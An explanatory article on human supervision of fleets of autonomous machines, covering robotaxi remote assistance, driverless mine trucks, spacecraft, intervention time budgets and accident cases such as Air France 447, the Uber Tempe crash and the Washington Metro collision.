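# Human oversight of fleets of autonomous machines where errors kill at once

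## What it means to oversee a fleet of hazardous machines

Human oversight of autonomous machines is the work people do to keep machines that control themselves from causing harm. It includes watching the machines, answering their requests for help, stopping them, and deciding beforehand where and how they may run. A fleet is a group of many machines that one organisation runs, usually with the same software and from one control centre. A supervisor is a person who watches such machines or is responsible for them, on site or from a distance. Before robotaxis existed, engineers worked on oversight for undersea robots, spacecraft, aircraft and process plants, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

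### Four settings

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 remote agents on duty at any one time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The software in each car decides when to steer, brake and give way, while people decide where the service runs, answer questions that the software sends them, and deal with police and passengers after a crash. An error kills when the car hits somebody. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that, after the impact, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

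At Greater Nammuldi, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, more than 50 driverless trucks haul loads of up to 300 tonnes. The fatal error here is a truck the size of a house driving over a car or a person on foot. BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes how the mine's owner, Rio Tinto, coordinates these trucks and some 300 others from a centre in Perth, 1,500 km away, with about one controller for every 25 trucks. People lay out the courses the trucks follow and control who enters the zone. Each truck's software detects obstacles with lasers and radar and decides when to slow or stop. A visitor's car may enter only after a controller confirms by radio that it appears on the system's virtual map, where it gets a protective bubble that makes the trucks keep their distance. Every vehicle also carries a red button that can stop the system.

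A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. An engineer usually writes the rule that opens and closes its valves, but a learned controller gets its rule from training, often by trial and error in a simulator. One such controller ran a column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days in 2022. A company that installs the same controller on forty columns has a fleet. On each column, the controller sets the heat and flow from moment to moment, while people choose the product targets, fix the limits on temperature, pressure and liquid level, and can switch to manual control. An error kills when liquid or pressure builds up until flammable or toxic vapour escapes. Fifteen people died at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 after operators overfilled a column and the vapour ignited. No learned controller was involved, but the hazard is the same.

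In a space habitat, automation runs the fans, pumps and valves that remove carbon dioxide, supply oxygen and carry heat away. The crew and ground controllers choose the settings, plan repairs and decide what to switch off when power or cooling runs short. People can die without a crash if carbon dioxide builds up around a sleeping crew, or if a cooling loop stops and the electronics that run the air system overheat. The air system has to keep running during a fault, whereas a haul truck can usually stop.

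### What the people do

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A computer runs the control loop without a person, repeatedly measuring, comparing the measurement with a target and correcting. The person sets goals and constraints from time to time, follows the results, and steps in when they look wrong. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) uses a model of three nested loops for drones. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the middle loop handles the route, and the outermost handles the mission. Working in the innermost loop takes so much attention that one person can run several drones only by leaving flight and routine navigation to the automation. Checking each aircraft's health involves all three loops, so the person still has some work to do however good the autopilot is.

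"Human in the loop" can refer to at least four jobs, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing.

| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Accepts or refuses every step the machine proposes | The machine waits |
| Watching with power to intervene | Follows the machine's behaviour and overrides it when something looks wrong | The machine carries on |
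| Answering questions on request | Supplies a fact or a suggestion when the software sends a query | The machine waits, settles the matter itself or goes to a safe state |
| Setting limits in advance | Fixes routes, speeds, pressures or weather conditions before operation | The machine runs within the old limits |

Researchers call it "management by consent" when a person must approve each action, and "management by exception" when a person watches and can veto. Porat and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Ruff and colleagues compared both with manual control, using simulated remotely operated vehicles in a target-finding task. Management by consent gave the best results. This is some evidence for keeping approval where a decision can wait, but it has little bearing on braking, because a car that waited for permission would hit what was in front of it.

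Real operations mix the roles. May Mobility, a robotaxi company, sets the pre-approved driving behaviour in advance and has its agents approve or suggest choices that fall outside it. Rio Tinto's controllers watch, but much of the mine's safety depends on maps and routes that people drew earlier. Setting limits in advance and watching the machines can both fail to prevent a crash. PACE Today, a trade publication, reported a collision between a driverless truck and a manned water cart that heavily damaged the truck and caused minor injuries to the cart's driver. The investigation found that the mine had inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The cart had a display of the trucks' intended paths, but its driver did not know what the truck was about to do.

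### Assisting, monitoring and driving from a distance

Three more terms describe remote work on vehicles. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers the vehicle's question or suggests a path, while the vehicle keeps control of its motion. In remote driving, the person directly controls steering, braking or thrust. In remote monitoring, the person observes the data the vehicle sends back, without controlling its motion.

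In practice, assistance is harder to distinguish from driving than these definitions suggest. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides driving software into three stages: sense, plan and act. A person is assisting if the vehicle uses their input only for sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The distinction does not depend on the equipment the person uses. For example, a person could turn a steering wheel to indicate "go round that object", and if the vehicle treats the movement as information about the object, the person is still assisting. Shi and colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because somebody who monitors needs to know what to look for and what to do about it.

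Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about this staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists cannot drive a truck and that the software acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. Tesla replied that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving, but it also described a tool that would let a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Nobody had used the tool outside training by February 2026. Under Shi and colleagues' test, whether this counts as driving depends on where in the software the prompt goes, and Waymo's letter does not give enough detail to tell.

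The word "assistance" can also make the human's role sound safer than it is. Shi and colleagues warn that when an assistant tells a vehicle it may proceed through an area where its software had detected an object, the software may then disregard the object, and its collision avoidance may no longer be reliable. They hold that somebody must then watch the vehicle continuously. Waymo says its agents do not continuously watch any car.

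### Levels of automation

In a 1978 MIT report on undersea robots, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how much a computer does. In the version later writers usually use, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer proposes one action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

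The scale is useful, but it mostly covers choosing and carrying out actions. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan himself and Christopher Wickens addressed this gap by separating four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another, so a single number for the whole system doesn't show which functions the machine has taken over. A plant may, for example, read thousands of sensors automatically and leave every decision to an operator.

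On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. Its software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives only preliminary findings. The car would rank high on the ten-level scale, since nobody steered it or ordered it to move off, but the level alone would not show that the decisive analysis was left to a person.

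Four functions are more awkward to use than one scale, and they overlap. For example, the agent's answer, which looks like analysis, also more or less selected the action.

### Hazard, fault, failure and safeguard

A hazard is a condition or source of energy that can cause harm, such as a loaded truck moving near people. A fault is a defect, such as a blocked sensor, a software bug, or a wrong road on the map. A failure occurs when some part stops doing its job, such as when the truck does not brake. A fault can exist in a system for years without causing a failure because the situation that would trigger it never arises. A safeguard is anything that prevents a hazard from causing harm or reduces the harm.

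*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) sorts safeguards in a similar way. Its "primary controls" prevent an incident by measures such as stopping work in bad weather, keeping people out of the autonomous area and cutting speed. Its "contingency controls" limit the effects once something has gone wrong, for example through machines that fail to a safe state. The code does not apply to remote operations centres, so this scheme leaves out the people who work in them. Shipping has a similar gap. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) found that only a few hazard studies of automated ships explicitly consider the centre on shore.

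A machine can also cause harm when every part of it is working. Neurohr and colleagues borrow a distinction from two car safety standards, one covering dangers from malfunctions and the other covering dangers from a design that meets an inadequate specification. The BBC's account of the mine includes a likely example of the second kind. Driverless trucks have lost traction on wet roads, and Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies human factors in mining at the University of Queensland, says the trucks need to get better at detecting moisture.

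Serious accidents usually need several safeguards to give way together. The psychologist James Reason pictured them as slices of cheese with holes, where harm gets through only when the holes line up. Engineers draw the same idea as a fault tree, which works backwards from the accident to the combinations of events that produce it. Suppose a car's software misreads a stopped school bus once in 100 encounters and a remote agent misreads it once in 100 as well. If the two errors are unrelated, both occur together in

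1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

encounters. The multiplication holds only if they really are unrelated. A poor camera picture could mislead both, and then the second safeguard adds much less than the sum promises.

In Austin, the software's ability to reject bad advice should have been a third safeguard. Senator Edward J. Markey's office, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, took the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. The incident supports some doubt, but it does not show that the software would follow advice to drive into a visible person. A car that accepts a wrong answer about a bus might still brake for a child it detects. But if the software sends a question because it cannot classify what is in front of it, it has little information to check the answer against, so the third safeguard is weakest when the car needs the other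 two.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a rival method by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, treats an accident as inadequate control. Somebody or something gave an unsafe command, or gave none, often while every component was working. The analyst first asks what the agent in Michigan could see and how the wording of the prompt shaped the reply, and then asks how often agents slip. This seems the more useful starting point for oversight, though it does not produce a probability, which regulators and insurers tend to want.

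### What changes with a fleet

NSW Resources, the mining regulator in New South Wales, says that remote-controlled and autonomous equipment can reduce the number of hazards but will introduce new risks. Some of those risks would exist with a single machine, but two things change when there are many.

One difficulty is dividing attention. A person overseeing 25 trucks has to choose which one to watch, and each switch takes time and loses some grasp of the situation. Burgess-Limerick warns that mine controllers' workloads can become overwhelming. Waymo avoids the choice by having no one watch. Instead, the car's software sends a request, and a free agent takes it. This saves a great deal of labour, but the software then largely determines when a human looks. If it misreads a scene without registering any ambiguity, it may send no request.

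The other is shared software. A fault in it is present in every car that runs it, whereas a bad human driver affects only one car. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, which for 3,000 cars comes to roughly 1,300 miles each. If the software mishandles a situation that arises once in a million miles, a single car would meet that situation about once in 14 years, but the fleet would meet it four times a week.

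Regulators already act on this basis. After a single media report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta in September 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a defect inquiry (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*) covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. On December 10, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. Shared software helps here because one correction can reach every car, whereas human drivers would have to be taught individually. A month after the recall notice, the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the Austin bus.

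## How much time a human has to intervene

A software recall can take weeks. Stopping one machine during one fault is a different task, and whether a person can do it depends first on time. The time to effect is the time between the start of a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. A supervisor can prevent the harm only if every step between the fault and the rescue fits inside it:

detection + alerting + understanding + deciding + link delay + machine response < time to effect

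| Term | What it covers | How engineers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From the start of the fault until a sensor, program or person registers it | Introduce a fault on purpose and find the first sign of it in the log |
| Alerting | From detection until a person attends to the alarm | Record the alarm, then the person's first glance or key press |
| Understanding | From the alarm until the person knows what is wrong | Pause a simulation and ask the person what is happening |
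| Deciding | From knowing what is wrong to giving a command | Record the time of the command |
| Link delay | The picture's journey to the person and the command's journey back | Compare synchronised clocks at both ends |
| Machine response | From the command's arrival until the danger is over | Test braking, valves or engines under realistic loads |
| Time to effect | From the start of the fault until the harm | Calculate or simulate the fault with nobody acting |

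Understanding and deciding are hard to time separately because both happen in a person's head, so most experiments report a single "takeover time", from the alarm to the person's first control input. If the average response only just fits the time available, many responses will come too late. A careful designer therefore compares the response time of a slow person on a bad connection with the shortest time in which an error could plausibly take effect.

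### A car and a distillation column

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and a remote supervisor who is already watching the right screen has to brake the car. With a one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, the car travels 3.5 metres before the picture arrives. If the supervisor takes three seconds to respond, it travels another 42 metres, then 3.5 more while the command travels back. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes a further 14 metres, so the car stops roughly 62 metres from where it was when the pedestrian appeared. It would hit a pedestrian 15 metres ahead after 1.1 seconds, before the supervisor had responded.

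A perfect link would save 7 of those 62 metres. Most of the distance comes from the time the human takes to respond, which better networking can do little to reduce.

A slow hazard gives people plenty of time to intervene only if they know it has started. Suppose a stuck valve lets liquid build up in a distillation column, and the level becomes dangerous after 20 minutes. A quarter of a second is about 0.02% of that time. The alarm could take five minutes to sound, the operator could take five more to work out which valve has stuck, and draining the column could take another five, which would still leave five minutes. But if the level gauge is faulty and nobody notices the problem until 18 minutes have passed, the operator has two minutes to drain the column, which takes five.

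### What the robotaxi companies told the Senate

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies how long a vehicle's request waits before a human begins to deal with it, and how long the vehicle then takes to carry out the human's input. Most of their figures cover only transmission time. The table combines the companies' letters with what his office learned in follow-up correspondence, including from Motional, Nuro and Zoox, three other developers of self-driving cars. The distances are for a car at 50 km/h.

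| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 1.4–1.9 m, 6.9 m at worst |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not reported | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not reported | 3.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported | 2.8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not reported | 4.2 m and 1.1 m |
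| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms | 4.6 m at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not reported | Not reported | – |

The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard gives a comparable figure for remote assistance, so each company in effect sets its own.

Transmission is only a small part of the wait. Waymo put the average time from a car's request to the agent's advice, including the time the agent spends reading and answering, at "a matter of seconds". A car moving at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in each of those seconds.

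The companies reply that their vehicles do not wait for a human in an emergency. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox wrote that its vehicles do not need staff to respond in real time to avoid a collision. Waymo said that its cars' requests are not designed to avoid collisions, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

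This is the right design for avoiding collisions. The senator's office objects that the companies assume a vehicle can always reach a safe stop without guidance, which is a fair objection but has little to do with connection delay. The office also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent in the Austin school bus case an outdated picture. Delay seems unlikely to explain the agent's wrong answer, because the agent was in Michigan, Waymo's median delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and a bus loading children stands still for much longer than that.

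When a person drives remotely, a low speed partly offsets the delay. Tesla's operators can take direct control only when the car is stationary or nearly so. At Tesla's 10 mph cap, a car covers 4.5 metres a second, so it travels 13 metres during a three-second human response, compared with 42 metres at about 31 mph.

### How long people take

The three seconds in the car example is a typical figure from research on drivers. In the usual experiment, a person sits in a simulator while the automation drives, often using a phone or watching a film. An alarm warns of something ahead, and researchers time how long it takes before the person first brakes or steers. They have run more than a hundred such studies, and the average times are mostly around two to four seconds, though some people take much longer.

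A remote supervisor would probably do worse than these drivers, who are already in the right vehicle, can look at the road directly and have no link delay. A driver who brakes quickly may also have reacted to the alarm without understanding the situation.

Ships should be easier to oversee because they usually leave more time to intervene. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested this with 32 people, some navigators and others gamers. Participants monitored simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. The researchers also varied the number of vessels and whether a decision-support system was available. Each participant first faced an event that the automation detected and handed over, then one they had to detect themselves.

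People performed worse when they had 20 seconds instead of 60, when they had no decision support, and when they supervised three vessels instead of one. Neither navigators nor gamers had a clear advantage. The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their estimated size, because the study tested five factors with only 32 people. Everyone did the handover first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second kind of intervention, which makes the two hard to compare.

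Other studies suggest that even 60 seconds may be short. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Shyshova and colleagues concluded from experiments on automated inland vessels that takeovers of more than 20 seconds are to be expected even in simplified scenarios. In a survey about conventional merchant ships by Wróbel and colleagues, responding and regaining a grasp of the situation took on the order of minutes, including the walk to the controls. The time available in hazardous situations was also several minutes, though it varied a lot, so a ship's crew may have little time to spare even with a hundred times as long as a driver.

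Researchers call the time available for a takeover the "time budget". According to *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover Preliminary Results* (2025), people's minds drift when a task does not need constant interaction, so a designer cannot assume that they will be ready to use the whole budget when the alarm sounds.

People can't react much faster than they already do, so Christensen and colleagues try to give them more time. Their software draws numbered paths over open water on a boat's camera image and passes the image to a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets pictures and text. The model picks one cautious path or has the boat hold its position, and an operator can override it with a joystick at any moment. This fits a draft code from the International Maritime Organization, which requires an automated ship that leaves its intended operating conditions to enter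 a predefined fallback state and notify the operator.

On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the scene awareness of slower ones. In scenes with a fire, the chosen manoeuvres moved the boat farther from the flames. A trial on the water showed that the whole chain, from alert to human takeover, could work. This is early evidence from one boat with one kind of sensor. The model's thinking time also counts against the time to effect, so a method that needs several seconds may suit a slow boat in a harbour but would be too slow for braking a car.

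### Time to effect in spaceflight

*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets NASA's requirements for spacecraft that carry people beyond low Earth orbit. In general, such a spacecraft must survive any single failure without a catastrophe. Engineers who want an exemption must state, among other things, the time to effect, which is the time from when the hazard occurs until its effects appear. If that leaves too little time to detect the hazard and react, they must rely more on the robustness of the design and may have to control the hazard in a different way.

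A software fault can make several flight computers that run the same program all fail when they meet the same unexpected condition, and in the worst case the only remedy is to restart them. Depending on the phase of flight, a restart may take longer than the time to effect. NASA therefore accepts "recover and repair" only where analysis shows there is enough time for it. Where possible, it prefers a backup that can take over the whole function, perhaps with different software.

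In some phases of flight, which Bayt calls "blackout zones", none of the available controls would act soon enough after such a fault. The engineers then have to explain why the risk is acceptable and get the exemption approved. People still control the risk in a sense, but they do so long before launch.

The early part of a launch from Earth is different because, Bayt reasons, letting the crew steer gains nothing if all they could do is follow the guidance system. For roughly the first 100,000 feet, a rocket has to keep its path and angle within tight limits or it may break up or overheat. The crew typically knows those limits only through the guidance system. The rules require a manual override for high-level automation only where switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe.

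A long time to effect allows other solutions. If a hazard develops slowly and a return vehicle is present, the crew may be able to go home, so the spacecraft may not need to control that hazard without help from Earth. A repair can also help justify an exemption if the crew can finish it, with some margin, before the hazard takes effect. Engineers must consider whether the crew will have the spare parts, tools, procedures and training for the repair.

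### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence of events almost to the second.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and one co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds later the other co-pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". Detection and alerting had therefore taken very little time. The aircraft climbed and slowed, and at 2:10:51 a stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the co-pilot at the controls kept making nose-up inputs.

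On Air France 447, all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit before the trouble started, and when he returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. The crew never diagnosed the stall. The recordings stopped at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone aboard died. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's account of the causes, which starts with the inconsistent airspeeds and then lists "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

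The crew had less than four minutes and 23 seconds to save the aircraft. An aircraft needs height to recover from a stall, so recovery must have become impossible some time before the impact. This is why the inequality includes machine response. But even the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous warning is many times what a driver gets, and the warning then sounded for 54 seconds.

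A lack of preparation may be part of the explanation, although all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, and the one who was flying had done his in February 2009. The alarm was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was by then deep in the stall. When the pilot finally pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the alarm came back. If he took the silence for an improvement, he would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake, but nobody can know whether he did.

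One crash cannot show how often a crew with minutes available will fail, but it shows that meeting the inequality on paper is not enough, because the time a person needs to understand a problem varies. A person with the wrong explanation may spend the extra time acting on it. The crew were also trained pilots at the controls of a single aircraft, with no link delay. A remote supervisor who has to work out which of 25 machines is in trouble starts from a worse position.

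### Setting limits before the fault

No live supervisor can intervene in time when a fault causes harm faster than a person can respond, such as when a car fails to brake for a pedestrian 15 metres away. Nor can a supervisor intervene in time when software fails in one of NASA's blackout zones, or when a fault goes undetected until the harm begins, however slowly it develops. More staff or a faster link would not help the pedestrian, but better sensors could reveal some undetected faults early enough for people to intervene.

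For faults that people still cannot correct in time, human control means deciding beforehand how fast the machines may go, where they may run and in what conditions. In the pedestrian example, a remote supervisor with the same three-second response and the same link could stop the car within 15 metres only if it was travelling at about 14 km/h or less. Software in the car might react in 0.3 seconds, but at 50 km/h the car would still hit the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. At 45 km/h it would just stop in time, so whoever set the street's speed limit could prevent a collision that neither the supervisor nor the software could prevent at 50 km/h.

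Rio Tinto's virtual-map check on visitors' cars works on the same principle, because it means nobody in Perth has to spot an unknown car in front of a moving truck.

Limits make a fleet less useful. Slower cars carry fewer passengers, and a rule that prevented every conceivable collision would not let the cars drive at all. A limit also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of when setting it. When the time to effect is minutes long, a live supervisor who is paying attention when a problem starts may still catch what the planners missed.

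## What happens to attention when the machines rarely fail

Having minutes to act doesn't help a supervisor who isn't paying attention when the problem starts, and a reliable machine gives them little to pay attention to. Psychologists have studied four effects that make people worse at catching a rare failure. All four can make a supervisor miss the same fault, but they develop at different speeds and need different remedies.

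| Effect | What gets worse | When it sets in |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | Detection of rare signals by somebody who is trying to watch | Within about half an hour |
| Over-reliance | The person checks the machine less often than its failures warrant | After a run of good performance, so it may be there when a shift begins |
| Loss of situation awareness | The person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next | While the machine makes the decisions |
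| Loss of manual skill | The ability to do the task by hand | Over months or years without practice |

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) distinguish two forms of over-reliance: "complacency", where people stop monitoring a system carefully, and "automation bias", where they follow its wrong advice without noticing the mistake.

### What the experiments found

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long a radar operator could keep watch effectively. In the experiment he published in 1948, people watched a blank dial for two hours. A pointer moved one step each second, but about 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later one.

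In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the stronger claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's results were milder, since people still caught more than 70% of the jumps at the end. But his signals came every two and a half minutes on average, far more often than a robotaxi makes a dangerous mistake, and missing a quarter of dangerous faults would be unacceptable in most of the settings here.

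Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested whether people rely too much on automation. Participants in a simplified flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while automation watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the automation missed. The automation corrected a constant share of faults for some participants, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and switched between those two rates every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant automation caught about 33% of the missed faults, and those with variable automation caught about 82%.

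The group whose automation had constant reliability did badly even when the automation missed nearly half the faults, so people seem to relax when a machine is consistent, whether or not it performs well. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught almost every failure. This suggests that over-reliance depends on having other work that competes for attention, which a supervisor of many machines always has.

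Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied how people make decisions after automation fails. People chose routes in a simulated navigation task with one of five levels of help from an expert system, from none to full automation. Then the system failed and they had to choose alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without help. They recalled the facts on the display about as well, but understood less of what the facts meant. The decline was smaller at the intermediate levels, where people had still taken part in the decisions.

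In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people perform worse when the automation failed. This drop in performance was most likely when the machine selected the action instead of only supplying and analysing information.

These results don't show that less automation would be safer. Suppose one system fails once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, while a better system fails once in 10,000 hours and its supervisor, who has grown complacent, catches only 30%. In 10,000 hours, the first has an average of two uncaught failures and the second has 0.7. The second system is still safer, but its designers would expect only 0.2 uncaught failures if they assumed the supervisor would still catch 80%.

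*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on situation awareness in people who monitor self-driving vehicles. Eighteen people monitored simulations of a car and a drone. After about ten seconds a tone sounded, and up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres a second. There were eight possible hazard positions around the car and 14 around the drone, spread over three altitudes. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of the hazard, or both.

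With screens alone, average self-rated awareness was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. With the vest alone, the averages were 23.7 and 21.5. Workload ratings were higher for the drone but did not differ reliably between screens and vest. This is some evidence that a supervisor will find aerial vehicles harder to follow, and that touch can help.

The vest results warrant caution because the outcomes were people's ratings of their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that links this rating scale more closely with confidence than with accurate knowledge. It would be surprising if people who could see nothing understood the scene better than people watching four camera views. The study was also too small to rule out a modest increase in workload. Since a tone announced every hazard after ten seconds, the experiment did not test whether somebody would notice one after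 a quiet afternoon.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, but the argument applies to any machine that runs itself until something goes wrong. It has five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest.
2. What is left is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
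4. People keep up all three by controlling the process themselves, which automation stops them doing.
5. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation.

It follows that automation leaves people the hard cases and takes away the practice they need for them.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, and Bainbridge supports each part of it separately. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for a few years may have become a beginner again. When the process starts to swing, they may not know whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own corrections. Something similar may have happened to the co-pilot of Air France 447, who destabilised the aircraft with his own inputs.

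Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need time to build up a picture of the current state of the process. In manual plants, they sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

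A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, then asks a person to check its decisions in real time. The person can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it. When it no longer can, the person takes over a process that is already out of control.

The argument is persuasive, but it applies to some fleets better than others. Waymo's remote agents do not drive the cars, so they have no driving skill of that kind to lose, although they can lose their sense of how the software behaves. If a machine can stop safely, nobody needs the skill to stabilise it. Bainbridge accepts this and recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. The difficult cases are machines such as aircraft in flight, which a person or an automatic system has to keep under control.

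Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most investment in operator training. This is awkward for companies that automate to save labour, because the systems that appear to save the most may also have the highest training costs.

### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had designed it to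 then delay braking for one second, partly to let the human operator take control.

The operator was looking down at her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

Over-reliance fits this case better than vigilance decline, which explains little of it because the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes and the operator was not trying to watch. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

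Watching television at the wheel broke Uber's rules, but it also looks like a predictable response to the job, which the company should have planned for. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though its managers rarely checked the videos from the cameras inside the cars. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second operator from each car.

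The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Drivers in takeover experiments need about that long on average. Someone already watching the road should be quicker, but would still have had little time to spare.

### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Bainbridge agrees that if people cannot watch for rare events, a machine must watch and sound an alarm, but asks who will notice when the alarm system itself stops working. Two accidents show how an alarm system can fail even while its alarms are sounding.

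On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reports nine deaths, including the operator of the moving train. That train was in automatic mode, with software controlling its speed and braking while the operator monitored the console and the track. The software kept trains apart by detecting which stretches of track were occupied.

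A faulty circuit reported one stretch of track as vacant when a train was on it. Under the fail-safe rule, a train that the system cannot detect receives no speed command, so its permitted speed falls to zero and it stops. The train behind gets no order to stop, and in this case, the NTSB found, it received speed commands up to the point of impact.

The circuit had been faulty for five days, long enough to repair it. But the system produced about 5,000 false reports of occupied track and 3,000 of vacant track every week, or one every 76 seconds, according to the NTSB figures in IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure*. Train operators did not report the circuit because brief losses of speed commands were common. According to The Washington Times (2010), the NTSB criticized staff for regularly ignoring thousands of alarms.

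Ignoring the alarms was foolish for the organisation, but it is easy to see how an individual learned to do it. If one alarm in 8,000 precedes a collision, a person who dismisses every alarm will be right 7,999 times out of 8,000. Repairing the circuits would have changed those odds, but telling staff to take alarms more seriously would not.

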